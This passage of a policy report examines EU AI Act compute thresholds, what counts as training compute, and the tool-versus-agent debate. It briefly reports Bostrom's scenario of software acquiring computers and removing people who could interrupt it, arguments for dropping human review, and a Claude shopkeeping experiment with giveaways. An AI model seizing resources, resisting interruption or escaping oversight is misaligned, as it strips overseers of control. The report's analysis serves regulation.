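| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | 30 | 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |
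| Erben and colleagues | 10^25 | August 2025 to August 2026 | None | 25–2,007 |

Epoch AI's ranges are the results of a cautious and an aggressive scenario, so they are not directly comparable with Kumar and Manning's intervals.

The number of models above the lower European threshold, 10^23 FLOP, has grown quickly as the frontier has moved far beyond it. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* lists two models above the threshold in 2017, 32 by 2022, and 127 by 2024, when another 94 had probably exceeded it. In May 2025 Epoch AI put the total at 324 or more.

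### What the actual counts leave out

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it cannot rule out. Its estimates exceed 10^26 for only two of the 33, Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The list stops around the middle of 2025, so 33 is a minimum for the current total. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies roughly the same number for that date. The list also counts a model and its fine-tuned variants as one, so a regulator who treated substantial modifications as new models would count more.

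Few of the entries rest on figures from the developers. Epoch AI rates its estimate as precise for only nine of the 33 models, and for eight it gives no number. For many of the others, its researchers estimated compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to the scores of models whose compute was known.

The researchers tested this method on models whose true compute they already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimate from its test results was 1.5 × 10^25. A regulator who relied on that estimate would have presumed that the model carried systemic risk, even though its real compute was below the threshold.

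The method also becomes less reliable as algorithms improve, because a newer model can reach the same score with less compute. Epoch AI therefore did not use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google model released after those on the curve. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores come partly from extra computation while answering. As a result, outsiders have the least information about the newest models, the ones regulators most want to identify.

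Nobody has published compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, the leading models whose developers keep the trained parameters private. In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Public data cannot show whether growth has slowed or companies have done larger runs that outsiders cannot measure.

Any public count for 2026 is therefore a minimum, and nobody outside the companies and regulators can properly check the forecasts for that year. A relative threshold would have the same problem if it depended on public estimates. If Grok 4 is the largest run, a threshold set at one tenth of the maximum would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the largest run is now five times larger, the threshold should be 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The European Commission should have better information than the public because it receives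 notifications from providers.

### Reasons to raise the number and reasons to lower it

Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023, roughly the size of the largest training runs that year. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they use about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP three years later, and the regulator must raise the threshold 125-fold to cover only models of that size. But the regulator must lower it to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to keep covering every new model as capable as those of 2023, if the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. The two thresholds then differ by a factor of more than 3,000, and the gap grows 15-fold each year.

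Both changes can happen at once because developers, as Erben and colleagues observe, have generally reinvested the savings from better algorithms in larger models. The most advanced models therefore benefit from both more compute and better algorithms, while small developers can use the same algorithms to reach abilities that recently required a frontier budget.

Erben and colleagues prefer raising the threshold, partly because they think training compute is still growing faster than algorithms are improving. They stress that the measurements are very uncertain: compute is growing faster if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, but not if it improves sixfold. They also warn that a lower threshold would cover many older models that nobody considers dangerous, so a regulator might have to exempt models developed before a certain date. They would lower the threshold only if other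 legal tools proved insufficient. One such tool is the Commission's power to designate smaller models, but the Commission can use it only after noticing a small, dangerous model.

Society may also get better at coping with a given ability. Suppose a new model can find security flaws in widely used software. At first, attackers may be able to exploit them. Once software companies have used similar models to find and repair most of the flaws, the same ability does less damage, and a regulator may reasonably stop supervising every model that has it. Erben and colleagues treat this kind of adaptation as a reason to raise thresholds over time. The strength of this reason depends on the danger. Companies can repair software in weeks, but a country may need years to prepare for a new biological weapon, and a model that can help make one may become cheap long before then.

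Limited staff are another reason to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues expect each assessment to need considerable technical expertise, and Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that nearly one new model a week will exceed 10^25 FLOP in 2028. This is one reason Erben and colleagues favour a threshold of 10^26. But a regulator could also keep the threshold and hire more people, or review similar models from the same developer together.

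## What happens when capability comes from outside the counted training?

Even a well-chosen threshold works only if developers count the right computation. The simple formula, six operations per parameter for each token, suits a model that learns from one large body of text and then answers questions immediately. Developers of many leading models now also let them practise on problems after the main run, train them on text written by other models, and give them time to reason before they answer. Developers would use these methods even if no law counted compute, because they produce better models, often for less money than a larger main run. But each method makes the counted training a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

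### What the European total includes

Under the AI Act's preamble, cumulative training compute covers activities meant to improve a model before deployment. The European Commission reads this broadly and says providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular whatever directly updates its parameters. They can leave out safety tests and other evaluations, as well as research that helps only because people learned something from it, such as a failed experiment.

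This broad count applies only to the 10^25 threshold. For the lower figure of 10^23, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, so a model trained on text its developer generated privately can have two official totals.

Erben and colleagues propose a somewhat narrower rule. By default, they would count computation that directly updates the released model's parameters. They would also count computation that produces training material that depends on the model's current state, because such material is of little use for training other models. They prefer a default to a list of techniques because nobody can predict which techniques developers will use next.

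| Source of capability | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning after the main run | Counts | Counts, including the model's practice attempts |
| Synthetic data (training material that a model generated) | Counts if private, including discarded samples; public data do not count | Does not count if other developers could reuse it |
| Distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) | The larger model's own training does not count | Only the larger model's work in producing the outputs counts |
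| Merged models | The training behind all the combined parameters counts | Shared training counts once; in some designs only the largest component counts |
| Longer reasoning after release | Does not count | Does not count |
| Scaffolds | Do not count | Do not count |

### Practice after the main run

In reinforcement learning, a developer gives the model problems whose answers software can check, such as sums or programming tasks. The model writes several attempts at each problem, the software scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Writing the attempts can take far more computation than updating the model's parameters.

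AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go purely by playing against itself, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, searching possible continuations before each practice move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on the resulting move took about 10^11, or 540 times fewer. A rule that counted only the parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count all of it, because the practice positions reflected the program's own ability at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

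AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, so the European rules would not have applied to it. But developers now train language models in a similar loop, and the share of compute that they spend after the main run has grown. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate the cost of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. They assume 1,000 tokens per example, 16,000 examples per training step and 9,000 steps:

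6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 1,000 × 16,000 × 9,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 1% of the compute in the main run. The figure for DeepSeek-R1's post-training is much higher, at roughly 20%, and Erben and colleagues admit that they would not have expected such a change a year earlier. The figure is a poor guide to 2026 models, because R1 is just one model from early 2025 and no other company with a reasoning model had published a detailed breakdown when they wrote.

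The share matters most for models near a threshold. If a developer spends a share s of its total compute after the main run, and P on the main run itself, the total is:

C = P / (1 − s)

If later training stages account for 1% of total training compute, the total reaches 10^25 FLOP when the main run uses 9.9 × 10^24. At 20%, a main run of 8 × 10^24 is enough, and at 50%, 5 × 10^24. A threshold that counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler suggested in 2024, would leave out more of the total as the later stages' share grew. The European and Californian totals include those stages, so they handle this change better.

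Even when all training compute is counted, the total does not predict capability well. Post-training used roughly the last 20% of R1's compute but improved its reasoning far more than that share would suggest, so two models with the same total can differ greatly if their developers divided it differently. Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, because compute estimates are too imprecise for smaller items to matter. R1's post-training was roughly at that limit, though the regulator could still ask for the details.

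Developers may also continue training after release, and the European Commission treats a provider's later versions as the same model, so the total keeps growing. If a model has used 9 × 10^24 FLOP at release and its developer adds 2 × 10^23 a month, the total passes 10^25 in the sixth month, when the model may already be in wide use. The preamble refers only to computation "prior to deployment", so a provider could argue that the later training does not count.

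### Learning from other models

Developers use synthetic data when good human-written text is scarce, or when they want many worked examples of one kind. They usually generate more than they need and keep the best. The European Commission counts all the computation used to generate private synthetic data. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps ten, the computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten.

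Generating training data with a model can take a lot of compute. A model uses about two operations per active parameter to generate a token, so one with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate 10 trillion tokens. If the developer keeps only one token in ten, getting 10 trillion usable tokens takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That puts the new model over the European threshold before its own training starts.

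If another developer had already published the same 10 trillion tokens, the computation used to generate them would not count. The Commission excludes it because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic text from other public text. As a result, two identical models trained on identical data can fall on different sides of the threshold.

Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the things to count. They compare such data to human-written data, which also has value for many models. They also doubt that anyone can measure the compute reliably. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of model answers with ratings, draws on 17 different models, and the companies behind many of them have not disclosed how much compute they used.

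Distillation uses another model's outputs more directly. In one common form, a smaller model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that a larger model (the teacher) assigns to every possible next token. The student learns more from each example this way than from the correct token alone. Developers distil models because small ones are cheaper to run and can fit on a laptop or phone.

Suppose a teacher with 200 billion active parameters took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It writes 2 trillion tokens of examples for a student with 20 billion parameters:

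- Writing the examples: 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^23 FLOP
- Training the student: 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The student model's total is about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, even though it learned from a teacher model trained with five times the threshold. Including the teacher's training would raise the student's total to about 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

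Lawyers have interpreted the Commission's position differently. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, a distilled model's compute includes the compute of the original model. Smaller variants of a general-purpose model would then also be general-purpose models. The guidelines partly support this reading, because the Commission treats whatever a provider does with a model after the main training run as part of the same model's life. But for the 10^25 threshold, the annex on training compute expressly excludes the training of a parent model used in distillation, even where the parent and the new model are the same.

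There is a good reason to leave the teacher model's training out of a student's count. If one teacher trains ten students, a rule that included the teacher's training would count the same 5 × 10^25 operations ten times, even for students that learned only to summarise emails. Erben and colleagues add that nobody knows how to work out what part of a teacher's training shows up in a student's abilities. The exclusion makes the count workable, but the count may then be lowest, relative to ability, for small models with very capable teachers.

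### Merging models

A developer can train copies of a model on different subjects, such as law and chemistry, and average their parameters to get one model with some skill in both. Developers also average versions of a model saved at different points in a single training run, which tends to make the result more reliable.

The total depends on whether the developer counts shared training once or once for each copy. Suppose a base model took 7 × 10^24 FLOP and each of two specialised copies took another 10^24. Adding the two copies' totals gives 1.6 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. Erben and colleagues would count the base only once, giving 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The European Commission includes the compute used to train the combined parameters, but has not specified whether a shared base counts once or twice. Counting it once seems more sensible, since the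 developer performed those operations only once.

The two approaches differ more clearly when a developer joins existing models into a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. If the developer combines ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP, the Commission's rule gives a total of 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, which gives 10^25. They think such combinations mostly use abilities the components already have, although they accept that developers could hide compute this way and that regulators might then have to add up the components. Counting everything could also discourage merging, which often adds much less ability than one would expect from the combined compute.

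Some developers keep several models separate and send each question to the one best suited to it. Erben and colleagues would not add up the training compute of these models, because routing does not change their parameters.

### When another company modifies the model

In the cases so far, the same developer made all the changes, but many companies fine-tune somebody else's model for their own customers. The AI Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider with its own duties. The European Commission considers it a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than one third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

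For example, if the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a company that fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^24 FLOP stays below the 10^25 threshold, but one that uses 1.2 × 10^25 becomes a provider. The modified model is presumed to carry systemic risk because the original is, so the company must notify the Commission and take on the stricter duties. If the original is below the systemic-risk tier, the new provider need only document its own changes and the data it used for them.

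The threshold is relative because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more compute. With a fixed threshold, a company could become a provider just by choosing a large model to adapt. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls one third a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach. The Commission expects more modifiers to reach it as they use more compute.

If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the limit at one third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. This can give oddly different limits to companies modifying the same very large model. A company that knows its base model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train can use up to 10^26 before it becomes a provider, while a company without that information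 becomes one after using a thirtieth as much.

The main objection is that small modifications can change a model's behaviour a great deal. If post-training took 20% of R1's total compute, for example, it took 25% of the compute used before it, which is below the one-third threshold. Another company that had turned the same base model into a reasoning model in the same way would probably not have become a provider under the compute test.

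Much smaller changes can matter too. Erben and colleagues examine preference training for the open model Tülu 405B, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This training took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to build the model. The average test score rose only from 58.2 to 61.2, but they warn that such techniques can greatly improve particular abilities that bear on systemic risk. In *Beyond Training*, a study of how governments might regulate AI models in use, Ansari (2026) points out that fine-tuning can also remove safeguards that the original developer trained into a model.

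In its defence, the Commission assumes that the original provider cannot reasonably predict how a modification above one third will affect systemic risk, so the modifier must assess it. This implies that the original provider should consider smaller changes in advance. That makes sense when the provider runs the model on its own computers and can see what customers do with it, but it is much less convincing for models that anyone can download and alter in private.

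The two European thresholds also leave a gap between them. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it with 2 × 10^24 more. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25, but the first company's own model is still below 10^25, and the modification is only 22% of the original compute, too little to make the second company a provider on the compute test. Unless the Commission finds a significant change on other grounds, neither company has to notify it. A lower fraction would close this gap, but would also give many small companies paperwork for harmless changes. The underlying legal test, whether the model has changed significantly, is better than the compute proxy. Another study in the same collection as Erben and colleagues' report proposes a framework based on changes in behaviour.

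### More computation for each answer

A finished model can also perform better when it uses more computation to answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. A model can reason for longer in one attempt, writing out intermediate steps and correcting them. Or it can make many separate attempts, from which software picks the best or most common answer.

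The second method can turn a rare success into a dependable one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and a 92% chance in 50. Repeated attempts only help if something can recognise the right answer. That is easy for a program that must pass a set of tests, or an attack that either breaks into a computer or fails, but not for a legal opinion.

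Longer reasoning and repeated attempts can increase the computation used for an answer 10,000-fold. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 10^14 FLOP to write 500 tokens. Reasoning for 50,000 tokens raises this to at least 10^16, and making 100 such attempts raises it to 10^18. The training compute on which the law relies stays the same throughout.

Improving a computer's performance by letting it compute for longer is an old idea. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second and used hand-written rules to decide which moves to ignore. Its strength came mainly from computation during the game, so training compute would have been a poor measure of how well it played.

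Ansari surveys three threshold regimes: the EU AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and the UK's emerging, non-statutory code of practice. None of them addresses inference. The survey leaves out American state laws, but California's definition does not count inference by users either.

The European compute total includes the inference a model performs to generate practice attempts or private synthetic data, but not the computation people use once the model is available. Autonomy and access to tools can also count towards designation, and the Commission advises providers who contest a classification to describe the tools they expect the model to use.

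Erben and colleagues think it right to leave out computation after release, because the thresholds apply to a model's developer and customers choose how to use the model. This reason is weaker for closed models, because their developers usually run them and decide how long they may reason. Such a developer could give the regulator a fairly good estimate of the computation used for a typical answer.

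### Scaffolds

A scaffold can turn a model into an agent, adding ability without changing any parameters. It might let the model search a company's files, or run a program it has just written, read the error message and try again. None of this adds to training compute, so a company that builds even an elaborate scaffold around someone else's model has modified it by 0% under the one-third rule.

The AI Act has separate rules for changes to AI systems, but they do not fill this gap well either. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, part of a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, Schnurr (2026) discusses a provider that adds tools and planning to a general office assistant. The assistant might then contribute to a high-risk activity, such as choosing whom to hire, even though nobody deployed it for that purpose. Under the Act, a company that changes a system's intended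 purpose to a high-risk one becomes its provider. That rule suits a deliberate decision, but Schnurr considers it a poor fit when the purpose emerges from what the system does.

### Combining training and inference in one measure

A regulator could try to repair the threshold by combining the logarithms of training and inference compute:

S = log₁₀(T) + w × log₁₀(I)

T is training compute, I is inference compute and w is the weight the regulator gives to inference. Logarithms are a reasonable choice because each tenfold increase in compute tends to bring a similar gain in accuracy, a pattern that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive from their theory. If w is 1, a model with a hundredth of another's training compute would get the same score if it used 100 times as much inference compute.

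Nobody knows the right weight for inference compute. Ansari gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers directly, but perhaps only 10^24 if it samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and they leave out the amount of inference needed. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues find that the best way to use inference compute depends on the task's difficulty and the model's ability. A weight that suited mathematics could be badly wrong for writing or biology.

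A larger difficulty is deciding what to measure. It could be all the inference compute a model uses in a year. The table compares a small chatbot that answers 100 billion questions at 10^13 FLOP each with a frontier model that answers 100,000 questions for a few research partners at 10^15 FLOP each. It also shows the frontier model's score if it later answers 100 billion questions a year.

| Model | Training compute | Inference compute in a year | Score with w = 1 |
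|---|---|---|---|
| Small, popular chatbot | 10^23 | 10^24 | 47 |
| Frontier model with few users | 10^26 | 10^20 | 46 |
| The same frontier model with many users | 10^26 | 10^26 | 52 |

The small chatbot scores higher than the frontier model, and the frontier model gains six points without any further training. The annual total mainly measures popularity, not capability. Popularity does matter, but reach is already one of the criteria for designation. The developer also cannot know the total before training, or even at release, so the measure loses the early warning that made training compute attractive to regulators.

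The regulator could instead measure the most inference compute that a model may use for one answer. A developer can state that limit on the day of release, but a customer can ask again, and a scaffold can combine thousands of answers into one piece of work. If the limit is 10^16 FLOP and a scaffold makes 1,000 calls, the task uses up to 10^19 FLOP, which adds as much to the score as a thousandfold increase in training. The developer cannot enforce any limit on a model that anyone can download.

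The remaining option is for the regulator to set a standard compute allowance, such as 10^18 FLOP per task. But if every model receives the same allowance, it adds the same number to every score, so the ranking again depends only on training compute. The allowance would be more useful in testing, where the regulator could see what each model achieves with it, but that testing can happen only after the model exists.

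## Is the difference between a tool and an agent one of kind or of degree?

A scaffold can turn a model from a tool into an agent without further training. If tools and agents still differ in kind, a law can define agents and attach duties to them. If they differ only in degree, lawmakers must choose a point on a scale, as they do with compute thresholds. The debate began in 2012 and was then about building safe machines rather than law.

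### Karnofsky's tool AI

The Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, expected a very intelligent machine to pursue some goal as effectively as it could, so its designers would have to give it exactly the right goal. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that most software does not work this way.

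Karnofsky's main example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take that route or ask for another. He argues that nothing in the program would lead it to trick the driver, because no part of it works to maximise a result in the world.

Karnofsky divides the work of both tools and agents into two steps. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives to it, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose which second step to use. He therefore thought that even a machine far more intelligent than people could run as a tool.

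One objection was that a tool may need more data, and collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky replied that a tool could work with the data it had and recommend what else to collect. Once experience had shown that particular steps worked as intended, people could let the tool take them without review. But as people drop more reviews, the tool gradually becomes an agent, with no exact point at which it changes.

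The proposal also depends on the quality of the summary. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites Stuart Armstrong's objection that a summary may omit the drawback that matters most to people, or make the plan look as attractive as possible. A long plan makes this more likely, since any summary must leave most of it out. If only the last step separates a tool from an agent, anyone with access to the software can replace that step.

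### Bostrom's reply

In *Superintelligence* (2014), whose main passages on this question Gwern quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines programmers who specify what counts as success and leave the software to search for a solution. Sufficiently powerful software would also plan the search itself, including what data to gather and how to use its computers. That plan might involve acquiring more computers or getting rid of people who could interrupt the work. Carrying it out could be catastrophic, even though nobody had meant to build an agent. Bostrom concludes that it would be better to build an agent on purpose, so that its programmers could see which criteria determine its behaviour.

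The argument is weakest in the step from making a plan to acting on it. A program that can only print its answer cannot acquire computers, however good its search is. The argument is stronger for software that can run code or browse the web, so its strength depends on how much access people give the software.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short post, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the software acts on its own. Someone asks a tool for the best plan their resources allow. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be better at carrying out the plan than anyone available, so the best plan may be to let the AI act. A person would still have to accept that advice, and the post alone does not show that people would.

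### The economic argument

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, gives reasons why they would. People usually want a result rather than advice about how to get it. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, and would often prefer not to drive at all. A person who checks every step also slows the work down. If human review takes up a share h of the total time, then even infinitely fast software can speed up the whole process by at most:

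maximum speed-up = 1 / h

If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed. A competitor who removes the person doesn't have this limit.

The pressure to remove a human reviewer grows as the software gets faster. Suppose the reviewer needs one minute per step. If the software takes ten minutes per step, removing the reviewer cuts the total time by only 9%. If the software takes one minute, removing the reviewer cuts it by half, and if it takes one second, by 98%. A company that had good reason to keep the reviewer at first may later find the delay hard to justify, even though the reviewer is no slower.

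Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because software that can act can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, a predecessor of the Go program described above, first reached professional level by learning to predict human moves. It became better than any human only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions missing from the human games. Gwern adds that an agent can always refrain from acting, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool.

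This last argument is about performance and leaves out the damage mistakes can do. An agent that usually does better than a tool may still be a bad choice if its rare errors are very damaging. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents. He also uses "action" very broadly, to include a network's choice of which part of an image to examine. Such choices may make software more capable, but a law could exempt them and still restrict actions that affect other people, such as sending an email or moving money.

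Gwern's discussion of Google Maps is more damaging to a sharp distinction. Google can test different versions on its users and collect new data from their journeys. Drivers who follow its directions change the traffic it then measures. Gwern suggests that the whole system may be an agent with a hidden goal, such as increasing use of the service, even though a person drives every car. On this view, Karnofsky's standard example of a tool already acts on the world through its users.

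Companies seem to respond to this pressure. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a campaign page from If Anyone Builds It about the dangers of advanced AI, says that AI companies are trying to make their models act as agents because users want it. The page is advocacy, but the companies' own advertising of agents supports this claim.

### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disputes the idea that very capable AI must take the form of an agent. He describes AI as a collection of services that each perform a limited task. He gives the example of a translation system, which might need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology, but which receives a text, returns a text and stops. Acquiring more computers or resisting shutdown would make it worse at that job.

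In Drexler's view, people can still have agents as one type of product among many. AI development can itself be a set of services, so rapid progress does not require a single system that improves itself. He therefore sees much less need to build the kind of agent Bostrom feared.

He also answers part of the economic argument by separating tactical decisions from strategic ones. In financial markets and on battlefields, fast reactions can be worth so much that people hand tactical control to software despite the risks. Strategic decisions have higher stakes but usually allow more time, so people can evaluate advice before acting on it and face less competitive pressure to hand over the decision.

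Drexler argues that people can do without risky agents, but they may still choose to use them. He expects people to want systems that plan and act in the world, and says that ways to avoid unplanned agent-like behaviour need further study. His division between tactics and strategy can also fail, because small tactical decisions can add up to a strategic one. For example, software that chooses a company's suppliers each day may, after a year, have determined which firms the company depends on.

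The boundaries Drexler relies on now depend mostly on how a model is used rather than on the model itself. One general language model can translate a letter, write a program and, with a suitable scaffold, run it. Still, a regulator could examine the factors Drexler identifies, which are how much time, access and freedom a system has to do its task.

### One model in four settings

Suppose a company's server is running out of disk space, and an administrator asks a language model for help. The same model could help in four ways:

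| Setting | What happens | Who runs the command? | Change to the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answer | The model explains that old log files often fill disks | Nobody | None |
| 2. Draft | The model writes a command to delete old log files, and the administrator copies it to the server | The administrator | None |
| 3. Run after approval | The scaffold displays the same command and runs it when the administrator clicks "approve" | The scaffold, with consent | None |
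| 4. Run unattended | The administrator asks for the disk to stay below 80% full, and the scaffold runs hundreds of commands overnight | The scaffold | None |

The model's weights (its parameters) are identical in all four settings, and the model may produce exactly the same text in the second and third. Only the scaffold and its permissions change. The scaffold first gets a connection to the server, and then permission to send each command's result back to the model and continue without asking.

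Suppose the folder of log files also contains the only copy of the company's payment records, and a command deletes them. The damage is the same whether the administrator copied the command, approved it or was asleep. In the second and third settings the administrator had a chance to notice the mistake, but in the fourth nobody had that chance.

A law could classify the software as an agent from the third setting onwards, when it first changes something outside itself. This matches Karnofsky's distinction between summarising and executing, and an inspector could check it from the scaffold's permissions. But the administrator makes the same decision in the second setting as in the third. A developer could avoid the law by having the scaffold type the command and leaving the administrator to press Enter.

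The law could instead start to apply at the fourth setting. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents partly by their limited human oversight, which fits that setting best. This version matches the danger more closely, because it depends on whether anyone could stop a harmful action in time. It is also harder to apply, since there are many arrangements between the third setting and the fourth. The administrator might approve a plan of 50 commands at once, ask to see only deletions, or tick a "don't ask again" box.

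The definition of an agent could arguably even start at the first setting, because a model that only answers questions may already be able to work unattended. That definition would suit a duty to test models before release, since the later changes need no further training. But it would make almost every capable language model an agent, so the term would no longer help distinguish agents from tools.

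The fourth setting is the best of these choices for duties on the company that uses the software. The difference between a tool and an agent is close to one of kind for a single command, since a person either had the chance to refuse it before it ran or didn't. For a whole system, the difference is one of degree, because it depends on how many commands run without that chance and how much harm they could do. It is therefore easier for a law to draw a fairly clear line around one kind of action, such as payments above a certain amount, than around "agents" in general.

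### Scales in place of a line

Gardhouse and colleagues cite two attempts from 2025 to describe these differences with scales. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel describe a system by four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The table applies each property to the server example and lists who seems best placed to measure it.

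| Property | What it measures | In the server example | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How far the system acts without a person's direction | Low when the administrator approves each command, high overnight | The company using the system, from its records |
| Efficacy | How much the system can perceive and change | One folder, or the whole network | Whoever grants the permissions |
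| Goal complexity | How involved a goal the system can pursue | Deleting one file, or managing storage for a year | Testers, with tasks of increasing difficulty |
| Generality | How wide a range of tasks it can do | Disk maintenance only, or any office work | The model's developer or an outside tester |

Four separate measurements keep differences that are lost when systems are just called "agents". A thermostat has high autonomy, because it works for months without instructions, but it can only switch the heating on or off. A language model that answers questions on every subject has high generality but, without tools, very little efficacy. The overnight server software is risky because its autonomy and efficacy are both high.

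None of the four properties measures how well a system does its work. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The model found products that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to anyone who asked. A later version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The model had a shop manager's autonomy but lacked the judgement to do the job well, so a law based only on autonomy would miss much of what went wrong.

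The other attempt, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington, defines five levels by the user's role. The user is an operator at the lowest level, then a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and finally an observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the software when needed, while an observer can only monitor the software or stop it.

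This scale is easier to use because a company can decide in advance which role its customers will have. The scaffold's developer would have to declare the level, and an outside assessor could check it by using the product. But the user can often change the level in the settings, as when the administrator stops approving commands and leaves the software running unattended. A certificate issued when the product went on sale would then be wrong, and only the company running the software would know.

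Scales describe systems better than a division into tools and agents does, but lawmakers must still decide where on a scale legal duties begin. With four properties, they need either four cut-offs or a formula that combines them, and nobody has established how much autonomy should make up for a given lack of efficacy. The attempt to combine training and inference compute in one score had the same problem. Some of the measurements must also come from the many companies that use AI systems, whereas a compute threshold requires measurements only from the few companies that train large models.

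### How long a task can a model finish?

Until recently, AI models left to work alone soon made mistakes, so most people used them as tools. This made the boundary between tools and agents look clearer than it was. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has measured how quickly models have improved at working alone.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon by how long tasks take human experts. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour will probably complete half of the tasks that take an expert an hour. The model may finish much faster, so the time horizon does not measure how long it works. METR gives each model a scaffold and tests it on more than a hundred software tasks.

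| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | Released December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | More than 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The length of the software tasks that models can complete grew about 270-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, or eight doublings in three years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and more recent estimates are closer to four months. The paper attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable, recovering better from mistakes and using tools more effectively.

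Small gains in reliability can greatly increase how long people can leave a model alone. If one mistake ruins the task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to 693 steps. The model hasn't changed in kind, but it can now do work that previously needed someone watching.

The longest time horizons are very uncertain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks used for this series, because too few of them are hard enough to show where the best models fail. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

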